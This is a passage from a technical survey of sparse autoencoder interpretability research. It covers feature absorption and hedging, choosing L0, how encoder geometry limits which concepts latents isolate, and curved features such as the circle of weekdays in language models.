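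If latent 2 is sometimes active alone, the same change would make z₁ negative on those inputs. To avoid this, all the values of latent 1 must rise by ε times the largest value that z₂ reaches while latent 1 is off. The decoder's offset can cancel this shift in the reconstruction, but the shift adds to the penalty. The change no longer lowers the loss if

largest z₂ while latent 1 is off ≥ (1 − cos θ) × average z₂.

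The opposite change, adding εz₂ to z₁, gives a second condition, which can fail only if the two latents are never off together.

Sparse, independent features meet the condition easily, because the average on the right includes all the inputs on which latent 2 is zero. Mutually exclusive categories can meet it too, and absorption turns a hierarchy into exclusive categories, so that the "dog" latent, for example, comes to mean "a dog, but not a labrador". Feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one in a larger dictionary, has the same effect. Dorrell shows that splitting can in principle continue until every direction in the data has its own latent.

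Even narrow latents cannot isolate every concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that if a group of ReLU latents is active together on two activations, it is also active together on every activation on the straight line between them. So if the activations for some other animals lie between those for different dogs, any group that is active together on all the dogs is also active on those animals.

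### Features that the dictionary leaves out

Absorption requires separate latents for the parent and the child. If the dictionary is too small to include one for the child, the parent latent goes wrong in a different way. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*.

They analyse an autoencoder with a single latent. In one case, the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. Suppose the latent's direction tilts from the parent's towards the child's by an angle φ. If the encoder uses the same direction and no offset, the average reconstruction error is

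0.3 sin²φ + 0.1(1 − sin 2φ).

For a small φ in radians, the first term rises by about 0.3φ² and the second falls by about 0.2φ, so a slight tilt always lowers the error. The error falls from 0.10 at the correct direction to a minimum of 0.07 at a tilt of about 17 degrees. In this case the reconstruction error causes the tilt, and raising the sparsity penalty did not remove it.

Hedging can occur even when features don't form a hierarchy. When two features occurred together more often than chance, an autoencoder with one latent mixed them only when the sparsity penalty was weak. When the features tended to exclude each other, the latent for one contained a negative amount of the other, and a stronger penalty did not prevent this. With two latents, the autoencoder recovered both features in each case.

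Dorrell finds a matching rule for what an optimal dictionary can leave in the residual, the part of the activation that it fails to reconstruct. Adding a small multiple of a missing feature's pattern to a latent's values reduces the error if the latent's direction lines up with the residual, but it can increase the penalty on inputs where the latent was off. If the feature varies widely while the latent is off, the added penalty outweighs the gain, so the dictionary can omit the feature. A stronger penalty allows more omissions. But "labrador" never varies while a "dog" latent is off, so the "dog" direction has to include part of the missing "labrador" direction, even if the two are perpendicular.

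To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents. They added 64 latents to a copy of each, then trained the original and the enlarged copy on the same additional text. They compared the original latents' directions in the two versions and measured how much of the difference lay along the new latents' directions, beyond the amount expected from random directions. This excess was largest in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, but it remained above zero at 65,536.

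In one case, researchers added a single latent, which learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most had responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. This is good evidence that a latent's direction depends on which other latents are in the dictionary. It doesn't establish that the direction, before or after the change, matches one in the network.

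### Pairs of opposite latents

Some latents in autoencoders for Gemma 2 are active on 10 to 50% of tokens and come in pairs with opposite directions. Dorrell attributes these pairs to activations that vary along a single line.

Suppose a variable takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often. If the decoder's offset is 0, one latent can reproduce the variable at an average penalty of 1. If the offset is 1, one latent can add 1 to reach 2, and an opposite latent can subtract 1 to reach 0. Each latent has an activation of 1 on a third of inputs and 0 on the rest, so the average penalty is only ⅔.

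Dorrell proves that one dimension never needs more than two latents. When the penalty is weak, the best offset is the median, so neither latent in a pair needs to be active more than half the time. A single latent is enough if the variable is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs. The pairs disappear in autoencoders that allow negative latent values, which supports this explanation.

### Checking the conditions on real autoencoders

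Dorrell tested the rule for pairs on a ReLU autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small as it processed web text. About 3,700 latents were active often enough to test, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs broke the rule.

The same autoencoder also passed on English Wikipedia, but it failed for some pairs on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text. On French text it is active almost everywhere, so a latent for words such as "as" and "like" is active only when the foreign-word latent is too. On English text, the foreign-word latent is almost never active when such grammatical latents are.

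The number of violations also varied with distance from the training layer, though less regularly. Dorrell found 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. The rule for residuals held on ordinary text in all three languages, but it failed narrowly for four latents on code.

Passing on the training data is weak evidence that the latents match features. Any dictionary at a minimum of this loss should pass, and a single token on which the child is active without the parent can be enough for it to pass. The failures are more informative because the latents stayed the same and only the inputs on which they were active changed. These failures indicate that a learned dictionary depends partly on which features occur together in its training data.

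### Choosing the wrong L0

Some choices of L0 damage the latents, though researchers often treat L0 as a free choice between a sparser description and a more accurate one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show this damage in *Sparse but Wrong*. They generated data from 50 perpendicular features with random correlations, about 11 of them present at a time, and trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 50 latents on it.

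With L0 set to 11, the autoencoder recovered the features. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent mixed features. Yet the wrong dictionary learned at L0 = 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore reject the true dictionary.

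When L0 is too low, training can move an autoencoder away from the correct dictionary. In a smaller test with two features present on average, the researchers started training at the true dictionary with L0 set to 1.8, and the latents still moved towards mixtures of correlated features. In the larger test, an autoencoder that started with L0 too high recovered when they lowered it to 11, but one that started with L0 too low did not fully recover when they raised it.

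The right L0 for a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead measured the average similarity between pairs of dictionary directions. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. For Gemma-2-2B and the small model Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used a few latents as inputs also did best near that value when tested on more than 100 tasks. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

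The evidence that a very low L0 does harm is stronger than the evidence for the figure of 200. For one Gemma layer, the similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0, and an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. In the earlier first-letter study, the best single latents occurred at an L0 between 25 and 100, depending on the layer. Different concepts may need different L0 values.

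Even the right L0 is not always enough to recover all the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set both L0 and dictionary size to match artificial data in which some features were much more common than others. The autoencoders recovered mainly the most common features, which have the largest effect on average reconstruction error.

### Separating the objective from the network

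These results change what a researcher can infer from an odd-looking dictionary.

| Observation | How the objective can produce it | What it may still reveal about the activations |
|---|---|---|
| A broad latent is silent on some of its cases | Merging a parent with its child lowers the penalty | The narrow feature rarely or never occurs without the broad one |
| Narrow latents replace a broad one | Exclusive categories need fewer active latents | The broad category contains distinguishable groups |
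| Two frequent latents have opposite directions | Latent values cannot be negative | Some quantity varies on a large share of tokens |
| A latent contains part of another feature | The dictionary or L0 is too small | The two features are correlated |

Neither absorption nor splitting is evidence that the network lacks the broad feature. The experiment on "short" provides better evidence because it measured how removing a direction changed the model's answer. The sparsity penalty has no direct influence on that measurement.

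### What Matryoshka training repairs

Matryoshka autoencoders, described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), address absorption directly because each of their nested dictionaries has to reconstruct the activation on its own. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "starts with S" but not "short". If the "starts with S" latent did not fire on "short", the small dictionary would lose that part of the activation. Absorption therefore increases the small dictionary's error, even if it lowers the full dictionary's loss. This fix adds the assumption that a small set of broad latents should describe the activation reasonably well without the narrow ones.

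The smallest dictionary is also a narrow autoencoder, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues showed the trade-off between hedging and absorption with one parent and three equally common children. When the small dictionary's loss had a high weight, the parent latent took in parts of the children. When the weight was zero, absorption returned. With a weight of 0.25, the two errors nearly cancelled. But when the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common.

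A Matryoshka autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B used five nested dictionaries, each given 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This weighting did better than equal weights or an ordinary autoencoder on several tests, including probing with single latents. Heavier weights on the small dictionaries did better on a test of removing unwanted associations, and the researchers could not fully explain why. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training keeps the early latents general but does not guarantee that the same ones will appear in another training run or at another L0.

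## What each type of encoder can and cannot pick out

Like the loss, the encoder's formula can cause errors, because it fixes the shape of the region of activation space in which a latent can be active. If a concept's activations don't fit a region of that shape, no single latent can be active on all of them and nothing else.

### From a formula to a region

Hindupur and colleagues split the encoder into two steps. A linear map first gives each latent a score, v = Ex + b. The encoder then replaces v with the nearest point in a set S of permitted latent values:

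z = the point of S that minimises ‖z − v‖².

Mathematicians call this second step a projection. For the ReLU type, S contains every list of numbers with no negative entries. The nearest such list to (3, 1, −2) is (3, 1, 0), which is what ReLU returns. The TopK type also limits each list to at most k nonzero entries, so with k = 1 the nearest permitted list is (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step function, and the step function is a projection onto lists of zeros and ones. Training therefore looks for the dictionary that gives the lowest loss when the latents are restricted to values the encoder can produce.

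A ReLU latent is active wherever its score is positive, and this region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU raises the threshold, which moves the boundary but keeps it flat. A single latent of either type can therefore pick out a concept exactly only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide it from everything else.

A TopK latent is active if its score is positive and among the k highest. If the encoder has no offset, doubling the activation x doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so whether the latent is active depends only on the direction of x. The latent is therefore active in wedges that widen outwards from the origin. This suits concepts that occupy different ranges of angle, including some that no flat boundary can separate. But TopK normally uses k latents for every activation, which suits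 concepts that all need about the same number of latents.

### Six clusters in a plane

Hindupur and colleagues first tested these predictions on artificial data in which each concept is a cluster of points. They placed six round clusters in a plane, 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The three outer clusters form a triangle around the inner ones, so any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster.

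The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. A latent scores 0.5 if it is active on the inner cluster and both of its outer neighbours. A better-placed flat boundary would include only one neighbour and score about 0.67, so the boundary's flatness explains most, but not all, of the shortfall.

The TopK result fits the theory less well. All six clusters lie at different angles, so TopK latents could in principle isolate each one, yet they scored fairly poorly on both the inner and the outer cluster. At high L0, the TopK autoencoder used just two latents as perpendicular axes for all the data. Two such axes reconstruct points in a plane well, and the loss doesn't favor using one latent per cluster. The shape of a region limits what a latent can pick out, but training may not produce every latent that the shape allows.

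### Clusters of different dimension

The second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions and had about the same total variance. If the same k latents are active for every point in a cluster, they can reproduce variation in at most k dimensions. With k = 32, this would leave at least 48% of the variance unexplained in the 62-dimensional cluster and 75% in the 126-dimensional one. Using different latents for different points in a cluster can reduce the error.

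TopK brought the error below 20% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster, this happened at k = 8. Because k doubled from one autoencoder to the next, the k at which the error first falls below 20% is known only to within a factor of two. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters and stayed below 20% on nearly all of them. The experiment did not include BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of latents and so avoids the strictest form of this problem.

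### An encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed another encoder, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), to remove both assumptions. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a learned point in activation space, and its score depends on the squared distance from that point:

vᵢ = −β‖x − wᵢ‖².

The constant β sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The encoder then projects the scores onto the set of lists that have no negative entries and add up to 1. With two latents at distances d₁ and d₂ from the activation, the first value is

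z₁ = ½ + ½β(d₂² − d₁²),

cut off at 0 and 1. The farther latent therefore switches off once the squared distances differ by 1/β.

Each SpaDE latent is active in a region around its prototype, so a concept no longer has to be linearly separable. The number of active latents can also vary, because the permitted lists can have one or more nonzero entries. In the plane, the closest cluster centres are a squared distance of 3 apart, so if each centre has a prototype and β is at least ⅓, only the correct latent is active at each centre. The trained SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. In the 128-dimensional test, the number of active latents almost matched each cluster's dimension under one setting.

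Instead of making these assumptions, SpaDE requires concepts to be separated by distance. It may also divide a concept too finely. On two-dimensional data, it split one cluster into two groups.

### A small grammar and an image model

The next test used a two-layer language model trained on sentences from an artificial grammar resembling English, with parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best latents had perfect F1 scores. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their best sparsity setting differed between parts of speech. TopK needed different values of k for different parts of speech to bring the error below 5%. The researchers searched for the best settings for the other types on this data but took SpaDE's sparsity setting from the artificial clusters, so the choice of settings did not favour SpaDE.

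SpaDE again had the best single latents when the autoencoders were trained on activations from DINOv2, a vision model, using pictures from ten classes. It had perfect scores for the tench (a fish), English springer, French horn and gas pump classes. These autoencoders had only 200 latents for activations with 768 dimensions, so the result is evidence about clustering image classes more than about superposition.

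Both tests also depend on parts of speech or image classes being the right concepts to look for. An encoder that groups nearby activations has an advantage when the labels correspond to clusters. A high score doesn't show that the network itself uses these categories.

### Does the encoder determine "what can be seen at all"?

Hindupur and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder "determines what can be seen at all". Their summary for a wider audience, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that if a concept lies outside the encoder's geometry, a latent "will never activate for it".

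The plane test contradicts the literal version of this claim. ReLU latents were active on the inner cluster but also on its neighbours. The different types of autoencoder also had similar reconstruction errors, so lost information alone does not explain why some had poor F1 scores.

Several latents together can pick out a concept that none of them isolates alone. Zhang and colleagues tested this by counting an activation as part of a concept only if every latent in a chosen group was active. On a cluster surrounded by others, the F1 score rose from 0.405 with one ReLU latent to 0.887 with seven, and from 0.441 with one TopK latent to 0.958 with three. On real image data, using five ReLU latents raised the score for tench from 0.446 to 0.768.

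Zhang and colleagues also prove exactly when this is possible for ReLU. Their conditions use the convex hull of a set of activations, which is the smallest region that contains them and the straight line between any two points in the region. One latent can isolate a concept exactly when the concept's hull doesn't meet the hull of all other activations. A group of latents can isolate it under a weaker condition, that no other activation lies inside the concept's hull or arbitrarily close to it. In the plane, a cluster surrounded by others meets the second condition but not the first. A ring-shaped concept with another cluster at its centre fails both, which matters for curved features.

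However, choosing the right group of latents required labels. Zhang and colleagues ranked latents by how well each matched a known concept, then combined the best matches. A researcher reading latents one at a time, without a list of concepts, would not know which to combine. The encoder's shape therefore makes concepts harder to discover, even when the latents contain enough information to recognise them.

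A further experiment weakens the claim that an autoencoder fixes in advance which concepts it can detect. Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders without tench images and found that combinations of latents could still partly detect tench. Groups of ReLU latents did better than single ones for 13 of 15 concepts (ten image classes and five ratings of written reviews). In a comparison of ReLU and TopK encoders, a single TopK latent gave the best result for 12 of the 15. The choice of encoder therefore matters mainly for what one latent can isolate.

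### When concepts overlap

In the cluster experiments, each activation belonged to only one concept, whereas a token in a language model can be a noun, part of a French sentence and part of a legal document at once. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that their reasoning about encoder assumptions still holds. They are right, although overlap between concepts changes which shapes are useful.

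Suppose three perpendicular features can each be absent or present with strength 1. The eight possible activations are the corners of a cube, and the first feature is present at the four corners of one face. A flat boundary halfway across the cube separates these four from the rest, so a half-space picks out the first feature exactly.

SpaDE handles this case less well. With one prototype at the end of each feature's direction, a fourth at the origin, and β set to 1, the first latent is active at the four corners where its feature occurs, but its value is 1 when the feature occurs alone, ½ with one other feature and ⅓ with both. Because the latents' values must add up to 1, they don't measure each feature's strength separately. If the first feature has strength 1 and the second has strength 0.3, the second latent is inactive. Different prototypes might do better, but success on exclusive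 clusters is weak evidence that SpaDE would work well on overlapping features.

Half-spaces can also fail when features overlap, if there are more features than dimensions. Return to the three directions at 120 degrees, w₁, w₂ and w₃, and consider two activations that contain the first feature:

0.3w₁ + w₂ and 0.3w₁ + w₃.

The midpoint of the first two activations is −0.2w₁. Because the three directions add up to zero, this equals 0.2w₂ + 0.2w₃, an activation without the first feature. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so if it is active on the first two activations, it is also active on their midpoint. No ReLU latent can therefore detect the first feature correctly in all three cases, even though the features are linear directions.

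*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a million features with 100 present at once, a nonlinear search needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear method needs about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions. These figures depend on idealised directions and on knowing the dictionary, but they make linear separability a doubtful assumption for language models too.

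TopK's fixed limit also affects autoencoders trained on a real language model. Zhang and colleagues studied how public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B represent the first letters of words. When absorption occurred in the TopK dictionaries, the broad latent usually still had a positive score but was inactive because k other latents had higher scores. In one dictionary of about 4,000 latents, the latent for words that start with "s" missed 682 tokens it should have covered, and 306 of those activated a latent for the fragment "st" instead. A ReLU encoder would have left the broad latent active wherever its score was positive, though training with ReLU can produce absorption in other ways.

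### The gap between one layer and a full search

An autoencoder encodes every activation with the same learned formula, while full sparse coding runs a separate search for each one. The autoencoder loses some accuracy as a result, which researchers call the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best sparse description of every activation.

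O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder with one linear map followed by a ReLU cannot in general recover the true feature strengths z from Dz, even when the dictionary D is correct. Suppose N features share a space of M dimensions, with N larger than M, and any two can occur together. Without the offset, the latent scores are Gz, where G = ED and E is the encoder's linear map.

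If feature i occurs alone with strength 1, latent i must have a score of 1, so Gᵢᵢ = 1. If feature j occurs with it, also at strength 1, the score of latent i must still be 1, so Gᵢᵢ + Gᵢⱼ = 1 and Gᵢⱼ = 0. The same holds for every pair, so G must be the identity matrix, which has N independent rows. This is a contradiction, because the scores are computed from only M numbers and G can therefore have at most M independent rows. Adding an offset doesn't help, because the values must be correct at every strength.

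The theorem is about recovering every possible combination exactly. O'Neill and colleagues point out that an encoder can still be accurate on most inputs from a particular distribution. An encoder can also identify the right latents but give them the wrong values, as it did in the plane when two features were present at equal strength. That error may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know which features are present.

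In tests with 16 artificial features in eight dimensions, three present at a time, the full search recovered values whose correlation with the true ones was more than 10% higher than the autoencoder's. O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small and scored 500 latents from each by how well a language model's descriptions of them predicted when they were active. The median F1 score was about 0.6 for both the ordinary autoencoder and a full search, but 0.83 for an encoder with an extra hidden layer.

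This result bears on Bricken and colleagues' worry that a powerful encoder might recover features the network cannot access. O'Neill and colleagues argue that a simple encoder is too restrictive because the activations result from many layers of computation. Their scores are good evidence that a stronger encoder can produce latents that are easy to describe. The full search had no such advantage, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to poor training. The original worry remains, because a latent can be easy to describe even if the network doesn't use it.

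A compromise is to repeat a simple encoding step a few times. Nelson and colleagues feed the current latent values back into the encoder so that each step can correct the last. In the plane, when two features are present at equal strength, one ReLU step gives each only half its correct value. The second step encodes the part missing from the reconstruction and adds another quarter, the third adds an eighth, and after five steps both reach 31/32 of the correct value.

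Nelson and colleagues used five steps in an encoder that also allows negative values. On artificial data, adding the steps reduced the reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001, and the overlap between the latents that two training runs activated on the same input rose from 49% to almost 100%. On real activations from Pythia-160M, the error fell from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap also fell, from 53% to 38%. The pattern was the same on DINOv2.

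One explanation, from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, is that the dictionary is a bigger problem than the encoder. They trained autoencoders on artificial data, then replaced the encoder with a full search while keeping the learned dictionary. Recovery barely improved, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. When they used the true dictionary, the same search worked well even with 10,000 features, including on combinations absent from the training data.

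Replacing the encoder after training cannot rule out the original encoder as the cause, though, because the encoder and dictionary learn together. Wrong latent values during training can push the dictionary towards wrong directions. In Nelson and colleagues' artificial data, dictionaries from separate runs matched almost perfectly with the repeated steps, but their similarity was only 0.93 without them. This suggests that the encoder affects what the dictionary learns.

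Using a full search during training as well has had mixed results. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that, with 100 artificial features, this method recovered the features almost perfectly from about 1,000 examples, while autoencoders still did worse when given more data. With 5,000 features, the directions learned with full search had an average similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones. On Gemma-2-2B, classifiers that used the full-search method's latents averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text tasks, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder.

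## Features that are curved or that unfold over time

All the encoders and searches compared so far rebuild an activation from fixed directions, but some concepts don't fit a single direction. The days of the week, for example, repeat in a cycle rather than growing from weak to strong. A model may store such a concept along a curved line or surface in activation space, which researchers call a *manifold*. Several latents together can reproduce the curve, but a researcher who reads them one at a time may never notice it.

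### The circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such shapes in two open models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They first had to distinguish a true two-dimensional feature from two ordinary ones. Latitude and longitude together fill a plane, but two straight directions describe them fully if they vary independently. Dog breeds may fill many dimensions, but one direction per breed is enough because each dog has only one breed. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it in either of these ways. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to at most two values.

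Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping latents with similar dictionary directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the weekdays appeared in order around a circle when rebuilt from one group, as did the months from another and the years of the 20th century from a third. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility. The search found few other interpretable shapes, and they could not say whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

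They then gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems. The researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Mistral therefore uses the plane that contains the circle. GPT-2 has the circles too but solved only 8 of the weekday problems, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

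### A year in four latents

A small example shows how latents can hide a circle. Place the twelve months on a circle of radius 1, with January at 0 degrees, February at 30 and so on, so that a month at angle θ has the activation (cos θ, sin θ). Take four latents with directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and let the encoder use the same directions with no offset. For February, the encoder returns 0.87 for the first latent, 0.5 for the second and zero for the others. The reconstruction is

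0.87 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0.87, 0.5),

which is correct. The other eleven months work equally well.

The first latent is active from November to March and strongest in January, so a researcher would probably label it "winter". The second is strongest in April and looks like "spring", and the other two look like "summer" and "autumn". These labels would predict fairly well when each latent is active, but they leave out that the months form a loop and that a latent's value is the cosine of an angle.

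Other dictionaries also reproduce all twelve months exactly:

| Dictionary | Average number of active latents | Average L1 penalty | How a latent looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 latents and an offset | 1.8 | 2.0 | active for nearly the whole year |
| 4 latents | 1.7 | 1.2 | a season |
| 12 latents | 1.0 | 1.0 | a single month |

Both measures of sparsity favour the narrowest latents, which pushes training towards giving each month its own latent if the dictionary has room. The pair of latents also needs a decoder offset of (−1, −1), because two non-negative values can reach only part of a circle around the origin. That offset applies to every input, so both latents would have to switch on to cancel it in text that mentions no month.

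Hue and other continuous quantities also take values between the twelve points. If only the nearest of twelve latents is active, the reconstruction loses about 2.3% of the squared length on average. With 24 latents, it loses about 0.6%. A larger dictionary can therefore reduce the error further by cutting the same curve into smaller pieces, which is one cause of feature splitting.

### Counting characters along a curve

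Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are in the current line. This count runs to 150, which makes it clearer why a model would represent a quantity along a curve.

The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Ten of them tracked the character count. One was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Usually two or three were active at once. The researchers also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components explained 95% of their variance. The ten latents reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks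 near each latent's own direction.

On a straight line, 150 counts would either crowd together or need a very large range of lengths. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while their vectors stay similar in length. It also allows a calculation that a single number doesn't, in which one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, rotates the curve for the current count until it nearly lines up with a similar curve for the line width. The two match best just before the line is full.

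When the researchers removed the six-dimensional space, the model's predictions got worse mainly where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the activation with the average for a different count, the model changed whether it predicted a line break. This is strong evidence that the model uses the curve. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, even though the counts don't lie on a line, so a good probe score is weak evidence that a feature is straight.

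The problem with labels appears in open models too. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports a search of public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. Many latents responded most strongly at a particular position in the line and less on either side of it, and the peaks of the top 20 in each model covered almost the full range from 0 to 149. The automatic descriptions of these latents often sounded plausible but missed their role in tracking position.

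### Spanning a curve or covering it in pieces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give these alternatives exact definitions. Suppose a curve or surface M lies in a flat space of k dimensions, as a circle lies in a plane. An autoencoder captures M with precision ε if one fixed group S of at most k latents satisfies

‖x − Σᵢ∈S zᵢ(x) Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

for every point x on M, where Dᵢ is the direction of latent i. The pair of latents in the table meets this definition for the months.

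Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways a sparse autoencoder can fall short. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own piece of the curve and the latents rarely overlap, as when there is one latent for each month. In *dilution*, several overlapping latents are active at every point, and the group has many more than k latents in total. The four seasons are a mild case of dilution.

Under their main theorem, capture is possible when the dictionary contains k directions that span the right space, the reconstruction error is low, and no two directions in the dictionary have a similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a circle, that limit is ⅓. Neighbouring latents in the twelve-month dictionary have a similarity of 0.87, so a dictionary that has already split a curve among several latents breaks the similarity condition. The theorem also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised search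 that can return negative values, so it gives little indication of what ordinary training will produce.

To test autoencoders on data with a known structure, the researchers built 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at once. The capture score was highest at about four active latents, with shattering below that number and dilution above it. But four shapes together occupy 10 or 11 dimensions on average, so four active latents can't span them all, and even the best score was some way from full capture.

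The researchers then studied nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, including temperature, colour, age, weekdays and years. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, most with 32,768 or 65,536 latents and about 85% of the variance explained. For each concept, they selected the latents whose directions explained the most and measured how much of the shape the best few could rebuild. If the autoencoders had captured the shapes compactly, the score would have levelled off at k latents, but it levelled off well beyond that, so the autoencoders were diluting the shapes.

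The published curve averages over all five types, so it doesn't show which type comes closest to capture. For weekdays, TopK latents divided the space by angle and ReLU latents divided it with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' account of encoders predicts. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some latents for the last digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

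Because latents can't take negative values, it takes k + 1 of them to cover every direction in k dimensions. This can explain only a little of the excess, since Bhalla and colleagues describe diluted groups as often ten times as large as k. A more likely cause seems to be that sparsity favours narrow latents. SpaDE, whose latents respond to distance from a learned point, doesn't solve the problem, because Bhalla and colleagues prove that points covering the sum of two shapes don't in general lie near either shape alone.

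### Regrouping latents by when they are active

If a curve is spread over many latents, a researcher can try to reassemble it. Engels and colleagues did so by comparing the latents' directions. This works when neighbouring pieces point in similar directions, but latents that span a plane may be perpendicular, and distant pieces of a curve may point in quite different directions.

Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, use joint activity instead. They record each latent i as sᵢ = 1 when it is active and −1 when it isn't, and fit a model from statistical physics, the Ising model, to the resulting patterns:

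P(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the link between latents i and j that remains after the model has allowed for all the others. Couplings are positive between latents that jointly span a shape, because they switch on together, and negative between latents that cover separate pieces of it, because one switches off as the next switches on. Since either sign can indicate a shared shape, the procedure groups latents by the size of their couplings, regardless of sign. It then checks whether each group's values vary in only a few dimensions.

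To compare the Ising couplings with simpler measures, the researchers used labels to pick the top three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Similarity of direction and ordinary correlation failed to sort the nine latents into their groups. The Ising couplings succeeded, but so did a much simpler measure, how often one latent is active when another is. This was a small test, since the method is meant to work on tens of thousands of latents without labels.

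The procedure recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias from a full BatchTopK dictionary. It also found a shape the researchers had not looked for, which follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They had shown that moving along the known shapes for temperature, age, years, colours and weekdays changes Llama's predictions smoothly. They report no such test for the new shape, so it is unclear whether the model uses it.

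In the temperature group in Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one latent is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another has a label about extreme heat. Each label describes one end of the temperature scale without mentioning the scale itself. Goodfire doesn't consider regrouping the most efficient approach and is developing new designs for finding manifolds directly. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround because the couplings are least orderly under dilution, which is the condition they found in practice.

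### Circles made of separate words

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) proposes a rival explanation for the circle of months, in which the network squeezes ordinary one-dimensional features into fewer dimensions than there are features. This can produce a circle as long as the features occur together in a circular pattern. Month names do, since neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages.

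Their main experiment uses a small network that takes a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage, compresses it into 1,000 numbers, and then estimates the original list from those numbers. The researchers know the true features because each one is the presence or absence of a single word. The directions for the twelve months still formed a circle.

A calculation with twelve features in two dimensions shows why this arrangement can help. Give feature i the direction √(1/6) (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ), with the angles 30 degrees apart. Suppose the strengths rise and fall together around the circle, so that fⱼ = cos(θⱼ − φ) for some angle φ. Reading feature i back along its own direction gives

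Σⱼ (1/6) cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) fⱼ = fᵢ,

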